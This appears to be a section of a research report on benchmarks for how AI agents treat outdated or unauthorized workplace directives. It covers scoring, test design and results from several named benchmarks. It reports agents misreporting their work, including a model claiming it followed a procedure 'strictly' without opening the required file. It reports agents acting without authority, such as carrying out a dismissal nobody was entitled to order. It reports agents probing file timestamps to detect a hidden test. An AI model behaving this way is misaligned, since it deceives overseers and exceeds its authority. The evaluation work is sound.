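A test can also ask the agent for the probability that a directive is in force. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for an in-force directive and 0 for a lapsed one. Lower scores are better. An agent that always answers 0.8 is off by 0.2 for 80 of the 100 directives and by 0.8 for the other 20, so its score is:

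0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

An agent that gives every directive a 0.8 probability of being in force is calibrated if 80% of them are. But its discrimination, the ability to tell in-force directives from lapsed ones, is no better than chance. Discrimination can be measured by how often the agent gives a randomly chosen in-force directive a higher probability than a randomly chosen lapsed one, counting a tie as half.

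| Agent's answers | Brier score | Calibrated? | In-force directive rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | 0.20 | No | 50% |
| Always 0.8 | 0.16 | Yes | 50% |
| 0.6 for every in-force directive, 0.4 for every lapsed one | 0.16 | No | 100% |
| 0.95 for 80 directives, of which 76 are in force; 0.2 for 20, of which 4 are | 0.07 | Yes | 88% |

The second and third agents have the same Brier score but opposite faults. The third is far more useful because a developer could correct its underconfident probabilities, while no correction would help the second tell the purge ticket from the restart ban. Calibration also depends on the share of a company's directives that are in force. If only half were, always answering 0.8 would give a Brier score of 0.34.

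An agent can estimate probabilities well and still act badly. Pochampally gave models 48 scenarios in two forms, one as a proposed action to judge and the other as a task to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out the task. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two forms differed in several ways, including that the task form never mentioned permission. A test of deference should record both what the agent estimates and what it does.

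### A proposed test with 24 cells

No benchmark described in this section measures all of this. The design below is a proposal. It crosses four features of a directive:

- **Authority:** present, absent or unknown.
- **Currency:** in force or lapsed.
- **Stakes:** low or high.
- **Metadata:** shown or hidden.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cells. Some cells contain a directive that nobody had authority to issue. Such a directive was never in force, so in those cells "in force" means only that nothing relevant has changed since it was written.

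The table gives the best action for the purge order, using the earlier costs. In the low-stakes cases, a full backup cuts the cost of a wrongful purge from 100 to 3. Where the metadata is shown, an authorized order confirmed this morning is 99% likely to be in force, and each lapsed one has a replacement notice. Where authority is unknown, half of the people who wrote the orders had the authority to give them.

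| Metadata | Authority | Currency | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Present | In force | Purge | Purge |
| Shown | Present | Lapsed | Leave the logs | Leave the logs |
| Shown | Absent | Either | Leave the logs | Leave the logs |
| Shown | Unknown | In force | Purge | Ask |
| Shown | Unknown | Lapsed | Leave the logs | Leave the logs |
| Hidden | Any | Either | Leave the logs | Leave the logs |

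When the metadata is hidden, the valid and lapsed versions look identical, so the agent can't be expected to treat them differently. With equal numbers in every cell, a quarter of these orders are in force, and leaving the logs alone has the lowest expected loss. The hidden cells therefore test whether an agent has a sensible default, and the other cells test whether it uses the information it has.

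Leaving the logs alone is right in 20 of the 24 cells, so an agent that never deleted anything would score 83%. Designers should therefore add a second set of cells in which doing nothing causes harm, such as ignoring an old order to back up the payment database every night. They should also publish the results for each cell, so that a company can weight them by its own mix of directives. Even with 50 different scenarios per cell, or 1,200 across the 24 cells, a rate near 50% in any one cell would be uncertain by about plus or minus 14 percentage points.

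### When experts disagree about the answer

As in training, designers can decide in advance whether the simulated company still wants the purge. But it takes judgment to say what the agent should have done with the evidence it had. Many of these cases can be settled by stating the consequences of each choice in the scenario. For the rest, several people who know the work should answer independently, seeing only what the agent could see.

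Experts will often disagree. Pochampally's three students were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split two to one on 70, and no answer had a majority on the other 7. A majority vote would treat the 70 splits as settled. Pochampally also used a Brier score to compare how often a model chose each action with the share of students who chose it. This keeps the disagreement in the data, but it rewards an agent for varying its answer in the same proportions as the students. For close splits, it seems better to accept either answer and penalize only actions that almost no expert chose.

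Designers should also check whether their findings hold under different labels. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three other raters, the rate of wrongly held actions rose from 28.1% to 41.1%, and the rate of wrongly allowed ones fell to 0.36%. The conclusion that models were too cautious held. But models had done 34.6 points worse on altered versions of famous incidents than on the originals, and the new labels shrank that gap to about 4 points.

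Answer keys can also be wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, found answers that contradicted the policies the agents had to follow.

Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over fairness in *CoworkerBench*, where agents spend a simulated workday among colleagues played by other AI models. For each of 100 tasks, a reference run had to pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong runs had to fail the checks written to catch them. Then 54 professionals did the same workdays. The specific checks mattered, because four of the five models that graded runs without them missed more than half of the failures.

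### Keeping agents from spotting the test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave more carefully than it would at work. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) tried to remove clues that could reveal the test. In their test, one agent reads a company's documents and builds a second agent to handle customer support. The researchers gave pages similar lengths, layouts and file names whether or not they contained real rules, and made the files' modification times uniform. Some building agents looked for clues anyway. One inspected timestamps to the nanosecond to find pages that a script had edited, and another's logs contained 86 mentions of a "hidden test".

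In a test of how agents handle old directives, most tasks should contain no conflict, so that the presence of an old ticket doesn't signal one. Valid and lapsed directives should be equally old and similarly written. In some cases the newest text should be wrong, so that an agent can't succeed by always trusting it. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes 18 questions for which a recent chat message contradicts the official policy and the policy is right.

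Asking the agent "how likely is it that this order is still in force?" before it acts would reveal what is being tested. Designers could ask in a separate copy of the run, or after the agent has acted. They should also vary the wording, because in DelegationBench, rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often one model chose to act by as much as 52.5 percentage points.

### Long handbooks and ranked sources

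Several benchmarks cover part of the problem. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey long company policies. Each of its 65 tasks puts an agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The researchers changed key rules in each handbook so that an agent couldn't rely on one it had seen before. Programs make 824 checks, 592 for required actions and 232 for forbidden ones. A run passes only if it passes every check for its task.

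In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting passed 36.2% of runs, the best result among 30 model configurations. In an earlier round, allowing one failed check roughly doubled the leading models' scores. In one task, a vice president ordered a dismissal by email, although the handbook gave that authority to two other people. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every run the researchers examined, including one in which it searched for the required authorization and found none.

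Another task forbade using laboratory results more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a result that was one day too old without opening the file, and reported that it had followed the procedure "strictly". Failed runs nearly always ended with such assurances, which is another reason to grade the agent's actions rather than its final reply.

HANDBOOK.md provides a lot of evidence about authority but little about lapsed directives, since only two tasks include a superseded handbook. It also can't measure whether agents ask the user good questions, because they are told not to ask any.

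*IH-Benchmark* tests whether models obey the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions. It has 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without one. Overall scores for 32 model configurations ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models followed the system's instructions over the user's in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user's over text in tool output in only 69.6%. Warnings about tool output helped some models much more than others. With the most detailed warning, Grok 4.20's score rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite's rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

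In the tool scenarios, the directive in the tool output never has authority, and the scenarios without a conflict contain no such directive. An agent that ignored every directive in tickets and wikis would therefore lose no points. The benchmark doesn't test lapsed directives either, so a high score can't show that an agent would respect the restart ban.

### Business rules that change

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests situations closer to the purge ticket. Its 50 tasks are built from the procedures of a payments company, with 789 documents that include both current and historical guidance. Programs check separately whether the agent reached the goal, obeyed the rules along the way, and left protected items alone. If an account must always hold at least $20, an agent that spends the whole balance fails, even if a refund later restores it. By the same reasoning, an unauthorized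 purge would fail even if it did no damage.

Claude Opus 5 passed all three kinds of check in 64.0% of tasks, with one run each. GPT-6 Sol averaged 61.3% over three runs but succeeded in every run on only 40.0% of tasks. Finding the right document was only part of the difficulty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score rose from 43.3% to 50.0% when it was given the applicable documents, and to 70.0% when it was instead given everything the customer knew at the start.

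Devanathan and colleagues tested agents on 668 support tickets, many governed by rules that changed over six stages. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones. The drop was only 3 to 7 points when an agent had rewritten the documents into an organized form and updated it at each stage. Old versions did more harm as they accumulated. On airline tickets for which the agent had every rule it needed, the success rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three when the agent also had six or more outdated versions.

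Their most relevant finding came from deleting the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The right response was then to leave the team blank or refer the ticket to a person. Six of the seven support agents instead sent every such ticket to a team named only in an old note marked as no longer applicable. As in the baggage task described earlier, removing current information made outdated information influential again.

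Both benchmarks make it easier to recognize rules that no longer apply than it often is at work. Zhao and colleagues state the dates and scope of their rules and exclude conflicts that nobody could resolve. In Devanathan and colleagues' test that isolates contradictory documents, the outdated pages carry dates or labels such as "draft". Neither result shows how agents would treat a ticket that finance had superseded without knowing it existed.

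CoworkerBench is a better test of authority, because its agents must work out what they are allowed to decide, promise or share. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 84.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50.0% in all three. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%, which is another reason to report the two kinds of error separately.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) places rules that conflict with an agent's task in workplace files, where the agent has to find them. In 14 tasks, the agent could destroy data that it must keep, such as mailboxes needed for a lawsuit. The user has left, and the software keeps prompting the agent to continue. This tests whether the agent keeps following a rule under pressure to finish, but not whether it would ask the user a good question. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) includes conflicting, dated and insufficient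 evidence, but its agents answer questions about records, which is easier to undo than acting on them.

### Logs from deployed agents

Logs of real work could provide data that simulated companies lack. To estimate the proportion of directives that are in force, a company could use the logs to choose old orders that its agents had read, then survey the people responsible for those orders, as suggested earlier. The logs would also show how often agents asked about an order, whom they asked, and whether anyone corrected the record afterward.

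Logs are much weaker evidence of whether the agent acted correctly. Serdar and Mertayak cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Approval fatigue may account for some of that, and the employee's mistaken approval of the purge would appear in a log as a success. A log may also contain no record that the agent ignored a rule.

Logs also show only the results of what the agent did. If the agent never deletes old logs, nobody learns which purge orders were valid. To find out, a company could have a person check a small random sample of directives, whatever the agent decided. The company would also have to limit who could read the logs, which may contain customers' data and private messages.
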